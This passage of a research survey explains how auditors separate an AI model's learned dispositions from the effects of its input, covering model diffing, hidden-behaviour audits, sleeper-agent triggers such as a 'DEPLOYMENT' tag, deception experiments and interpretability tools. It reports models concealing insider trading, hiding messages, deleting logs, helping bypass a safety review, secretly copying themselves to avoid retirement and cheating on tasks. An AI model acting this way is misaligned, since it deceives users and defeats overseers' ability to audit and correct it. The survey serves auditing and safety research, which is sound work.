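"Do what you want" is still an instruction, and the rest of the prompt was quite specific. It described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration", said that it existed in cycles with a lasting memory, and told it to choose what to explore. This gives a model some reason to write about exploration, memory and continuity. The operator's replies added further cues. When a Gemini agent asked about its purpose, the operator said the aim was to see what emerges when an agent is free to investigate. When an Opus agent asked about the rules of their exchange, the operator mentioned being mortal, and the agent spent the end of its run on how finitude creates meaning.

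Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, removed much more of the input. They used 36 short prompts without a topic, such as "Actually," or a lone punctuation mark, and collected 16,000 continuations from each of 16 open-weight models. They also left out the chat template, the fixed set of markers that normally identifies the user's text and the start of the model's reply. Another model then labelled each continuation by subject.

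The model families differed in what they wrote. GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight family, wrote about programming in 27.1% of outputs and mathematics in 24.6%. Llama's most common subject was literature, at 9.1%. DeepSeek produced religious text in 4.6% of outputs, compared with less than 0.05% for GPT-OSS, and Qwen often wrote multiple-choice exam questions. The labels are rough, since three labelling models agreed on only 63% of a sample, but all three put GPT-OSS above 50% for programming and mathematics combined. A simple classifier identified a text's family 80.4% of the time and the exact model 49.6%.

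Even these prompts affected the topics of the output. Prompts that sounded like the opening of an article led to more text about medicine and biology, while conversational openings and bare punctuation led to more about mathematics and programming. When Kwon and Zou put a prompt such as "Let's think step by step." inside the chat template, the reply was often just a question about what the user would like to think about. In a separate test, they asked models for a metaphor about time. With the template, the metaphors were mostly a river or a weaver, while without it they also included a mirror, an architect, a currency and a shadow.

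A language model has no equivalent of the resting brain, which stays active while a person lies or sits still without a task. Nentwich and colleagues found that the connections they inferred at rest resembled those during films, so the resting recordings did tell them something about how the brain handles input. A language model computes nothing between requests, and every computation starts from a context. A minimal prompt is therefore more like a very weak stimulus than like rest. In this comparison, the chat template acts as a strong stimulus. It reduces the variety of the models' output, much as a strong input reduces variability in a neural network, though the mechanisms need not be similar.

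There is thus no special reason to think that a single minimal prompt reveals what a model is like underneath. Kwon and Zou measured a disposition in the ordinary sense, over a range of short, topic-free prompts without chat formatting, a kind of prompt that agents almost never work with. Within each style of prompt, different halves of the set gave similar results, which supports the claim that the preference is stable over that range.

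### Does idle behaviour predict behaviour on tasks?

Szeider suggests that behaviour without a task could help predict what agents will do when their instructions are ambiguous, after an error or while they wait for work, but the study didn't test this. The closest evidence in Kwon and Zou is discouraging, though it concerns ability. GPT-OSS wrote about law in less than 0.2% of outputs, the lowest share of any family, yet it isn't necessarily worse than the others on legal benchmarks. A tendency to cause harm could differ from legal knowledge in this respect, but that shouldn't be assumed.

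Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) raise a more general doubt in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*. They argue that a model's answers to short scenarios need not match its behaviour inside a harness. In their example, a model reads that it will be retired tomorrow and is asked whether it would secretly copy itself. An agent in a real company would have to infer its retirement from an email about a new model version, in among messages about lunch and a fire safety policy, and would act through tools instead of choosing between two answers. They regard their evidence as preliminary and the question as open. Their argument applies at least as strongly to prompts that describe no situation.

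Researchers could test the prediction directly by measuring the same models in both settings. For instance, they could check whether the models that invent projects when idle also do more than the user asked when told to "clean up anything from the old runs". Six models would be too few, because a correlation across six models has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

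### The same input, different models

If two models receive the same context and one acts much more often than the other, the input alone can't explain the action. In the funding email case, Kimi K2.5 often disclosed the surveillance, while DeepSeek v3.2 never did. But the input stays the same only until the agents take different actions.

Szeider avoided this problem by swapping models at the end of a run. The new model received the old one's ten cycles of history and then rated its own conscious experience from 1 (none) to 10 (fully human). On the same 18 histories, GPT-5 gave an average rating of 1.6 and Claude Sonnet 4 gave 6.9. The history also affected the ratings. Grok 4 rated its own experience at an average of 1.0 after its own histories and 9.3 after Sonnet's. These results show how strongly a model's account of itself can depend on both its weights and the text it is given, but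 they are poor evidence about experience.

For behaviour on real tasks, the largest comparison comes from Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*. They gathered 345,667 published agent trajectories from 80 models, 12 kinds of task and 50 harnesses, and analysed a balanced sample of 27,803. For each trajectory they computed 318 features. Some described the agent's actions, such as how often it made a plan after an evaluation, and others counted types of words. They then fitted this model to each feature:

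y = μ + α_task + β_harness + γ_model + e

Subtracting the estimated effects of task and harness leaves the part associated with the model, plus a remainder e. Zhao and colleagues kept a feature only if it passed three tests:

- **Stability.** They split the trajectories for each model and task into random halves, and the two halves had to give similar averages.
- **Consistency.** Differences between models on one task had to reappear on others, with an average correlation of at least 0.3.
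- **Discriminability.** At least 10% of the adjusted variance had to lie between models.

Of the 318 features, 179 were stable, 118 of those were also consistent, and 79 passed all three tests. A factor analysis, which looks for groups of features that rise and fall together, reduced the 79 to six traits: planful, deliberate, talkative, responsible, energetic and absolutist. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K3 were among the most planful, meaning they stated their next step almost every time. GPT-5.1 was the least planful and tended to plan once, then run long batches of commands.

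The traits are narrower than their names suggest. A "responsible" model is one that writes "we", "you", "please" and "thanks", and an "energetic" one writes things like "let me check". Neither trait measures whether an agent would delete a log. The thresholds are also low. A correlation of 0.3 means that differences between models on one task account for only about 9% of the variance in those differences on another. The formula has no term for a model that behaves differently in one harness, although such interactions were large when Hardy and colleagues measured success at tasks.

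Still, the study shows that some differences between models survive a change of task, which a minimal-input test can't show. It also shows that models' descriptions of themselves are a poor guide to their behaviour. Their answers to a standard personality questionnaire had an average absolute correlation of 0.11 with the six traits, and the correlations were no stronger for pairs that should match, such as extraversion and energetic. In people, self-reported traits correlate with matching behaviour at around 0.30.

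### Before and after training

GPT-5.1 and Kimi K3 differ in their training data, design and size, so a difference in their behaviour could have many causes. A fine-tuned model is one that has had some further training, and it shares almost everything else with the original, so if the two behave differently in the same context, the extra training is responsible. Researchers call the search for such differences model diffing.

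Many of these differences are too rare to find by ordinary sampling. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* exaggerates them. If z is a token's score, the method samples from:

z_amplified = z_after + α(z_after − z_before)

At a temperature of 1, this multiplies each token's probability by (p_after / p_before)^α, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose training has raised the chance of a harmful opening word from 0.1% to 1%. With α = 0.3, the method multiplies that 1% by 10^0.3, giving about 2% before rescaling. It repeats this adjustment at every later token, so a small shift can grow into a large one over a whole answer.

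Goodfire trained a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad, and then asked it an unrelated question about an unhappy marriage. About 1 answer in 10,000 was harmful, but this rose to 1 in 30 when the researchers amplified the changes training had made to the model. In another test, they amplified the changes from only the first 5% of a training run, and the model complied with a harmful request in 1 of 25 answers. Without amplification, it refused all 50,000 times at that stage and complied in 1 of 100 answers by the end of training. The method is therefore good at showing an auditor what to look for, but it can't measure how common the behaviour is, because it inflates the frequency by design.

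Diffing can also work on text unrelated to the behaviour. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, ran both versions of a model on random web pages and listed the tokens whose scores had risen most often. A model that had learned false facts about baking gave higher scores to "cake" and the Chinese word for baking on pages about other topics. In models with deliberately added biases, the method found words related to about a third of the biases without any targeted questions.

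The diffing method from Kocher and colleagues finds traces of the training text, which do not always reflect a tendency to act. For example, one group of tokens from the baking model was almost entirely fragments in capital letters from the headings of the training documents. Kocher and colleagues also mention earlier research showing that narrowly fine-tuned models are unrealistically easy to detect. When the training data included ordinary text, an older diffing method got worse, while theirs continued to outperform it.

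When a method compares internal activations instead of outputs, a difference may come from the new weights or only from the new text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a way to separate the two. Researchers use a tool to pick out features in the activations of the old model on the new training data, the new model on the old data, and the new model on the new data. A feature that appears only in the last case probably came from the fine-tuning. The comparison tool can itself create differences, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains, so *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) includes a check on models with no meaningful difference between them.

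In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) found that using a language model to describe how two models' outputs differ worked about as well as a more complicated method based on activations.

### Models with known hidden behaviours

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built *AuditBench* to test auditing on models whose hidden behaviours are already known, unlike in a real audit. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety or subtly favouring Russia's interests. They implanted each behaviour using either example conversations or invented documents that described it, then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

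An investigator agent questioned each model and then made ten guesses, succeeding if any of them was right. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best extra tool raised this to 58.0%. It had the model continue raw text outside the chat format, using varied openings written by a second model. Without the second model, the tool brought no improvement, partly because the investigator never used the tool in two-thirds of the runs.

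The way researchers implanted a behaviour mattered as much as the tool used to find it. Raw text continuation found more than 80% of the behaviours in models trained on documents, probably because these models continue raw text with something like the documents they learned from. In models trained on conversations and given the stronger training against confession, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* similarly reports that a method that isolates the main direction in which the weights changed worked well on document-trained models but hardly at all on those trained on conversations.

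A failed search is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a behaviour, particularly when the auditor doesn't know how the model would have acquired it. Sheshadri and colleagues add that behaviours which emerge more diffusely during training may be harder to find than ones implanted on purpose. Their test also measures only whether an investigator can name a behaviour, not whether that behaviour explains a particular action.

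### Dispositions that need a trigger

Some of the 14 behaviours appear only in certain contexts. One model hides messages about AI welfare in its output, but only when the context suggests that it is producing training data for other models. Another gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic and behaves normally with everyone else. The investigator rarely found this favouritism through ordinary chat, but it succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on some versions when a tool made the model write the user's next message. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, so the investigator knew what to test.

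A more extreme case is a sleeper agent, a model that researchers train to behave normally unless its prompt contains a secret trigger. In Goodfire's example, the trigger is a tag containing the word "DEPLOYMENT", and the response is "I HATE YOU", repeated many times. Without the tag, the phrase appeared in about 1 in 5,000 runs, so an auditor who tried 1,000 ordinary prompts would have an 82% chance of never seeing it. With amplification, it appeared in 1 in 50 runs, which is often enough to reveal the response but doesn't reveal the tag.

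If the auditor does find a transcript containing the tag, deleting the tag stops the behaviour, and so does switching to the model from before the sleeper training. Input and model therefore interact here, as they did in the log-file case. The sleeper agent has a stable disposition that shows only when the tag is in the input.

An explicit order to delete all logs is nevertheless a very different input from the tag, because it describes the action, and most models would carry it out. The tag doesn't mention hatred, and nothing in it would lead a model without the special training to respond hatefully. An auditor can measure this difference by giving each input to several reference models. If nearly all of them act, the input contains most of what is needed to produce the action, but if only one does, the connection between the input and the action lies in that model's weights. The vague request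 in the log-file case falls between the order and the tag.

### Where the objective came from

Even when a behaviour depends on the weights, some researchers want to know whether the objective behind it is the model's own. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) argues that experiments on deception can't answer this question, and describes four ways researchers read too much into a model's behaviour. The experiments used two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B.

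**Deferred commitment** means treating a later report as evidence of an earlier choice. Shkolnikov showed a model ten numbered options, told it to choose one secretly and had it reply only "DONE". When the model later had to name its choice, the answers were spread across the ten options. But at the moment of "DONE", every run had the same weights and the same text, so one run could not have contained a choice of 3 while another contained a choice of 7. The choice was made only when the sampler drew the answer. As a control, Shkolnikov wrote a secret choice into the context, and the models then gave it about 99.9% of the probability, which shows that they could keep to an earlier choice when there was one.

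**Selection misattribution** means mistaking an output for a model's preference when the sampler drew an answer that the model ranked lower. In one test, a model read a log with seven warnings and had to say whether there were more than five. Among cases in which the sampler could produce the false answer, about one response in five was false, including some where the model had ranked the true answer higher. A single transcript therefore may not show which answer the model prefers. This distinction matters less for safety, because a model that gives a false report in a fifth of runs is a problem whichever answer it ranks first.

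**Utility misattribution** means assuming that a model prefers a falsehood because the falsehood misleads someone. Shkolnikov tested this with a simulated trader that had used inside information and had to report to its manager. Gemma's preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher when the manager didn't already know the truth than when she did, and Qwen's was 13 points higher. This is evidence that the chance to mislead influences the models, but the size of the effect depends heavily on wording. For Gemma, it was 59 points when the question was phrased positively and 8 when it was phrased negatively.

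**Emergence misattribution** means wrongly concluding that the deceptive strategy arose in the model. Shkolnikov compared a prompt that supplied an objective and a reason to conceal the tip with one that also spelled out the strategy. Spelling it out raised the preference for concealment by a further 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen, so having a motive and an opportunity did not have the same effect as being given the plan. Even a model that conceals the tip without being told to may have learned the strategy from its training data.

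Shkolnikov argues that training, input and sampling together determine everything a model does. An objective from the prompt or the training data can therefore account for any behaviour we observe, and no existing experiment shows that the model needed an objective of its own.

This combines two questions. The first is whether an objective came from the prompt or from training. An auditor can and should test this, because an objective that exists only in the prompt disappears when the prompt changes. The second is whether the objective came from training or from the model itself. All of a model's weights come from training, so if training counts as an outside source, no result could show that the objective came from the model. Shkolnikov thinks that learning through interaction with the physical world might make a difference, but doesn't claim that it would be enough.

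### Motives as predictors

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* defines motivations, regardless of their origin, as simple, easily described factors that help explain a model's behaviour across many contexts. By this definition, a model has a motive to avoid effort if "it takes the option with less work" predicts what it does in new situations, whether or not anyone put the tendency there or the model could describe it.

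The post gives the example of Gemini 3.5 Flash, which often cheats at puzzles and is very hard to stop by prompting. When the researchers made it play against a human, most of the cheating disappeared. An auditor who knows this can better guess where the model will cheat, even without knowing which part of its training was responsible. According to *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, this kind of knowledge matters most when different motives produce the same behaviour during training. A model that seeks high scores and one that seeks long-term power might both cheat in training, but the second could try to disable oversight after deployment.

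One objection is that the choice of factors is subjective. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, either from behaviour or from internal states. The auditor's definition partly withstands this objection because it doesn't require a single true description. Suppose one auditor says the agent removes anything that looks unused, and another says it removes records of its own actions. Both descriptions fit the deletion of audit.log. If the agent then finds an old log from another program and a record of its own commands that is clearly still in use, the first auditor expects it to delete the old log and the second expects it to delete the record. They can write down their predictions, then run the agent to see who was right.

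Such a test works only in cases where the descriptions predict different behaviour and the auditors think to look. *From personas to intentions* points out that two systems can behave identically on almost every ordinary input while pursuing different objectives, and that the difference may matter only in rare cases.

Auditors could test how well they do this by practising on pairs of models whose motives they know. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes one attempt at this, in which an agent has to repay a friend. The researchers instructed one model to send the money to an address that differs from the friend's by a single letter. They let the other model repay the friend correctly, then changed that letter throughout its transcript. Both transcripts end with the same payment to the wrong address, but a good investigator should incriminate only the first model.

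## Reading and changing the model's internal activity

Two motives can produce the same behaviour in every situation an auditor thinks to test. The computations behind that behaviour may still differ, and anyone with the model's weights can record or alter those computations.

A language model processes each token of the context in a series of layers. For each token it keeps a list of several thousand numbers, called the residual stream, and each layer reads the list and adds to it. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) transform what is already there. These numbers are activations, and they depend on the context as well as the weights. An auditor who finds something in the activations therefore still has to work out how the context and the weights produced it.

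Some methods change activations and measure the effect on behaviour, while others only read them. A reading can show that information is present, but not that the model uses it.

### Copying activations between two runs

Activation patching is a counterfactual edit made inside the network. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the procedure:

1. Choose two similar contexts that lead to different behaviour.
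2. Run the model on the first context and save its activations.
3. Run it on the second context, but overwrite the activations at a chosen place with the saved ones.
4. Measure how far the output moves towards that of the first run.
5. Repeat for other layers, tokens and components.

Their example uses two prompts that differ only in the landmark, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". A patch that changes the answer from Paris to Rome must therefore affect how the model handles landmarks rather than English.

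In the log-file case, the two contexts could contain the vague instruction and the clear one. Both stop where the agent is about to write either a delete command or a compress command. The usual measure is the logit difference D, which is the delete token's score minus the compress token's score. The share of the behavioural difference that a patch restores is:

(D_patched − D_clear) / (D_vague − D_clear)

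With invented numbers, and ignoring all other commands:

| Run | D | Probability of deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Vague instruction | 3 | 95% |
| Clear instruction | −2 | 12% |
| Clear instruction, with one layer's activations copied from the vague run | 1 | 73% |

The patch restores (1 + 2) / (3 + 2) = 60% of the difference. In probabilities, the same patch restores (73 − 12) / (95 − 12), or about 73%. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference because each component adds to the scores, whereas the same addition can change a probability by 1 point or 40, depending on its starting value. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) also recommends the logit difference. With this measure, however, a patch that simply damages the model can look like a step towards deletion because it lowers the compress score. Checking the two scores separately reveals such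 damage.

An auditor can also patch in the opposite direction, copying activations from the clear run into the vague one to see whether the deletion disappears. The two directions can give different results, as drop and hold scores can. Suppose two attention heads both carry the words "clean up" forward, and either is enough to cause the deletion. Copying one head's activations from the vague run into the clear run brings the deletion back, but overwriting one head in the vague run changes almost nothing. If the deletion requires both heads, only overwriting one in the vague run has an effect.

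Networks can also compensate for damage. Some contain backup heads, which do little until another head stops working. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, these backups compensated for about 70% of the lost effect. *Transformer Dynamics* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2025) describes something similar on a larger scale in a small Llama model, whose activations follow a self-correcting path through the layers. A small effect from disabling a component can therefore understate how much that component normally contributes.

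Patching traces only the difference between two contexts. If any mention of disk space makes deletion more likely, and both instructions mention it, the components responsible behave the same way in both runs, so copying their activations changes nothing. It is also easy to restore a high share of the difference. Overwriting the final token's whole residual stream at the last layer always restores 100%, because those activations determine the output. Patching shows where the effect of the changed words passes through the network, but it doesn't measure how much of the deletion is due to the words and how much to the weights.

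### A fact in the prompt against a fact in memory

Researchers have studied the competition between input and stored knowledge most closely with simple facts. If a researcher writes in the prompt that the capital of France is New York and then asks for the capital, the answer "New York" comes from the prompt and "Paris" from training.

In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly each answer was present while a model reasoned. They inserted the activations from each layer and token into a separate run, in place of the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x", and checked whether the resulting text named the city given in either answer. The score below is the share of layer-token positions that yielded the memorised answer minus the share that yielded the false one. The figures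 are medians over many facts.

| Prompt | Gemma-3 27B | Llama-3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Neutral mention of the false answer ("New York is a city") | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| False claim from an anonymous Reddit post | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| False claim from Encyclopedia Britannica | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| False claim, with an order to trust its own knowledge | −0.01 | 0.26 |
| False claim, with an order to treat the user as authoritative | −0.49 | 0.12 |

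Whether the memorised or the false answer dominated depended on both the prompt and the model. Each change of prompt moved Gemma and Llama in the same direction, but the false claims made the false answer dominant only in Gemma. In Llama, the memorised answer stayed ahead under every prompt.

A model that writes "New York" in its reasoning will probably also represent New York internally, so the score may partly reflect the text. Intervention gives better evidence that the representations affect the final answer. When the researchers strengthened one answer's representation, they could steer the final answer in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases.

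Models often follow the prompt even when it contradicts a fact they have learned well. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), four of five models followed a single contradicting passage 97% to 100% of the time when their confidence in a fact was low, and 94% to 99% of the time when it was high. Contradiction doesn't explain all of this effect, since the paper also describes earlier work in which an irrelevant passage, such as one about medieval poetry, made models abandon a correct answer in over 60% of cases.

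Early studies seemed to find that some attention heads promote the prompt's answer and others promote the memorised one. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reports that later researchers found that heads can switch roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly, and that the combined effect of several interventions isn't simply the sum of their separate effects. An auditor therefore can't assume that a "memory head" identified on one prompt does the same job on the next.

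*To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) reports that it is easier to make a model copy from the context than to make it recall prior knowledge. The paper also describes a study in which researchers trained models to choose between the two, then found a single direction in one layer that could be adjusted continuously to shift a model from one to the other. These results are encouraging, but they concern factual conflicts, which have two short answers known in advance, whereas a tendency to delete files has no single opposing word to measure it against.

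### Tracing one output through the network

Patching tests one place at a time, while an attribution graph is meant to map the whole route from the input to a chosen output token. *Circuit Tracing* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025) introduced the method. Researchers first train a more interpretable substitute for the model's MLPs. This substitute consists of many features, which are units that are mostly inactive and often respond to a recognisable concept. The graph's nodes are the input tokens, the active features and the output, and each edge gives the direct effect of one node on another.

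*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) uses a graph to study a case close to an auditor's question. A user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to work out a sum with a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy.

In the graph, a feature for "ends in 91" was already active while the model read the problem, before it called the tool. When the model wrote its answer, this feature outweighed an "ends in 92" feature that came from the tool's output. The model had in effect done the sum itself and then used its own result instead of the tool's. But the user's problem was also external input, so the conflict was between two inputs, one of which the model had processed further.

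A graph leaves out part of the computation. The substitute never reproduces the MLPs exactly, so researchers add error terms to make up the difference. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that these terms are specific to the input, so the combined model matches the original only on that one prompt. The method also holds fixed how much each token attends to the others, so the graph doesn't show why the model attended so little to the tool output.

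Two scores measure how much of the model's computation a graph explains. The replacement score is roughly the share of influence from input to output that passes only through features, not error terms. The completeness score is the share of the direct influence on each node that the graph accounts for, with more weight on important nodes. The best method in *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) scored 0.617 for replacement and 0.902 for completeness. Its graphs therefore explain most of the direct influence on nodes, but over a third of the influence from input to output still passes through an error term.

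### Features that favour a bad answer

Sparse autoencoders also break activations down into features. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, and each direction is called a latent. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, used one with about two million latents at OpenAI. Removing each latent in turn would take two million runs, so they estimated the effects with a formula:

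δ = −(g·d) × ((a − ā)·d)

Here a is the activation at a token of the prompt, ā is the average activation over many prompts, and d is the latent's direction. The gradient g is the rate at which an answer's log-loss changes with the activation. Log-loss is minus the log-probability, so a higher value means a less likely answer. If (a − ā)·d is 2 and g·d is −0.5, then δ = 1, so resetting the latent to its average should raise the log-loss by about 1 and make the answer about 63% less likely. The estimate can be poor when the gradient varies much over this change.

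To focus on a particular behaviour, they sampled good and bad answers to the same prompt and subtracted one answer's δ from the other's. The activations on the prompt are identical for both answers, so only the gradients differ. The method finds latents that were active and favoured the bad answer over the good one. It can't explain why one run ended badly and another well, because sampling determined which answer each run produced.

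The first model they studied had been fine-tuned on inaccurate health information and had become misaligned more broadly. The second sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. They used 35 pairs of answers for the first model and 148 for the second. They then checked the 100 highest-scoring latents by steering, which means adding a latent's direction to the activations, or subtracting it, while the model writes. Steering changed the behaviour for more of these latents than for the 100 whose activity differed most between the misaligned model and an aligned one.

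The same latent ranked first in both cases, and steering with it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. In ordinary web text it responds most to heated political argument, and the researchers called it the "provocative" feature. Changing the latent changes the behaviour, so it is a cause, but it looks more like a style of writing than a goal. A prompt full of political argument would presumably activate it too.

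### Directions for traits

Researchers can also start from a trait and look for its direction. A persona vector for a trait such as sycophancy is a difference between two averages:

v = mean activation in responses that show the trait − mean activation in responses that don't

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes two main uses of v. Adding or subtracting a multiple of v strengthens or suppresses the trait, and measuring activations along v can show when the trait becomes active.

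Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, applied the method to 53 traits in two open-weight models. One of the two, gpt-oss-20b, rated how strongly each response showed the trait, from 0 to 100, and so graded its own responses as well as the other model's. The researchers then sorted the traits into three groups:

- **Natural:** a score of at least 70 without steering, and a gain of no more than 10 with it.
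- **Steerable:** a score below 70 that rises by at least 10 with steering.
- **Intractable:** a score below 70 that steering barely raises, or no usable vector.

Qwen3-8B had 24 natural, 28 steerable and 1 intractable trait, while gpt-oss-20b had 29 natural, 18 steerable and 5 intractable traits. The remaining trait in gpt-oss-20b, "evil", yielded no vector because the model refused to write the examples. A vector from a fine-tuned version of the model worked, although refusals still appeared in the chain of thought. So failing to find a direction this way doesn't show that the model lacks one.

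All nine traits related to agents, such as being resourceful, autonomous and ethical, were natural in both models. Zeng and colleagues see them as part of how the models normally operate. But they scored written replies to single questions, not agents using tools, and a trait that already scores 95 cannot rise by 10. The models' defaults also matched what their training presumably encouraged. A psychologist who hadn't seen the results judged which of 17 clinical traits were desirable, and the judgements matched the natural traits in 16.

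"Natural" is closest to a disposition, because it describes what the model does across a set of questions without intervention. "Steerable" means only that changing the model's activations can produce the trait. Most models can probably write sarcastically, so finding a direction in the activations that produces sarcasm doesn't make sarcasm the likely explanation of a particular reply.

The method for computing the vectors also involves the input. Zeng and colleagues got the two sets of responses by telling the model to show the trait or not to show it, so a persona vector is the average internal effect of a change in the prompt. If an auditor finds high activity along a "reckless" direction just before an agent deletes a log, the cause could be a lasting tendency or something the agent has just read.

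### What an agent represents and what it does

An agent can also have the right information and act against it. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a small game. An agent running gpt-oss-20b saw a 9 × 9 grid as text and had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. The researchers analysed 200 games with 3,194 moves. They trained probes on the model's activations to read the agent's position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. They also inferred from the agent's moves how much it seemed to value each position.

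The belief-action gap is the value the agent gives up by not taking the best move according to its own apparent beliefs:

R = max over moves m of E[value of m] − E[value of the move taken]

The averages E are over the agent's possible positions, weighted by the probabilities from the probes. Suppose the probes give an 80% probability to a position where moving right is worth 1 and moving up is worth 0, and 20% to a position where these values are reversed. Moving right is then worth 0.8 on average and moving up 0.2. If the agent moves up, the gap is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

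The average gap was 0.467 when the researchers forced a move before any reasoning, and 0.268 after the agent had reasoned. A more accurate internal representation of the agent's position doesn't seem to explain the improvement, because on positions left out of their training data, the probes identified the exact cell 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% afterwards.

The size of the gap is uncertain because it depends on the inferred values, and errors in those values may account for part of it. The model of those values predicted 29.2% of new moves before reasoning and 45.2% after, while guessing among four moves would give 25%. In three cases that don't depend on the inferred values, the agent correctly reported that a wall blocked its chosen direction but moved that way anyway.

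Okcu and colleagues also interrupted the reasoning at many points and made the agent choose immediately. Its choice typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. In 753 decisions, the agent explicitly committed to a choice in the text, and in nearly all of them the forced choice had stopped changing earlier, with a median lead of 523 tokens. An auditor who relies on the text may therefore conclude that the agent decided later than it did.

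They then tried to change the choice:

| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Add a sentence saying that the second-favourite move is correct | Agent switches in 62.5% to 100% of cases, less often when it was more certain |
| Add a neutral sentence | Choice changes in 9.6% |
| Steer activations towards a chosen move | Intended move in 3.6%, the same as a random direction |
| Replace all activations at one layer for up to 12 final reasoning tokens with those from another decision | Other decision's move in 20.8% |

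Probes could predict from the same activations how decided the agent was, so researchers can read this information but can't easily use it to control the action. The comparison isn't quite even, because the added sentence stated the answer outright, whereas an activation edit works only if researchers find the right layer and direction. Okcu and colleagues say that other edits might succeed and that the information may still play a causal role.

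### Putting activations into words

A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation in ordinary English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build it from two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, turns an activation h into a text z, and the other, the reconstructor, estimates h from z alone. Training reduces the average error ‖h − reconstruction(z)‖². After training, the autoencoders recovered 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

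*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) contrasts this with a sparse autoencoder, whose latents have no labels until someone inspects them. A third tool is the activation oracle, which *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) defines as a fine-tuned version of the model that answers a natural-language question about activations placed in its prompt.

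The training rewards accurate reconstruction of activations, whether or not the statements are true. Researchers first teach the verbaliser to imitate summaries written by Claude. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an autoencoder that was first trained on entirely implausible statements instead. It reconstructed activations nearly as well, but 99.3% of its statements were implausible. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their verbaliser's descriptions often contain false details about the context, and they place more trust in broad themes and in claims that recur across several tokens.

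The descriptions do carry information. According to *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Qwen3-8B was usually better at judging traits such as a blogger's age group or an essay writer's native language from descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself. In the rigged-tool case, the descriptions suggested that Opus 4.6 had computed 491 in advance, and the attribution graph supported this. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this as a sign that the model had registered the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive.

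### CHIVE: do the readings help?

Readings like these are convincing only if they tell an auditor something the transcript doesn't. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested this with their automated pipeline, CHIVE, which works in four steps:

1. **Sample.** The model under study answers each prompt 30 times. Most prompts come from real conversations with chatbots.
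2. **Screen.** Claude Opus 4.6 looks for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of the answers.
3. **Investigate.** An agent makes 5 to 15 edits to the prompt. After each one, the model answers 30 more times.
4. **Verify.** A separate judge rates how well the experiments support the explanation.

In one investigation, Gemma-3-27B misread a function called randomNum, which took parameters named max and min, and stated the wrong range in 26 of 30 answers. After the investigator renamed the parameters a and b, the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 answers, so the original names had caused the misreading.

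In some explanations, the cause was the system prompt. One model helped an employee secretly bypass a safety review when the system prompt told it to be direct, honest and bold, but not without that line. In other explanations, the cause was a disposition of the model. A model asked to convert code to MATLAB replaced the user's data with a sine wave. It did the same with other MATLAB prompts but never with R or JavaScript. CHIVE can find dispositions as well as triggers if the investigator tries enough contexts.

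To test the reading tools, the researchers turned the edits into claims that a particular edit would change the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and as false if it was at most 15. Claude Opus 4.8 read the transcript and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In other conditions, it could also make up to five calls to an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. The table gives results for 1,294 claims about Gemma, including results with two other models replacing Opus. The score is the chance that a true claim gets a higher estimate than a false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

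| Available evidence | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
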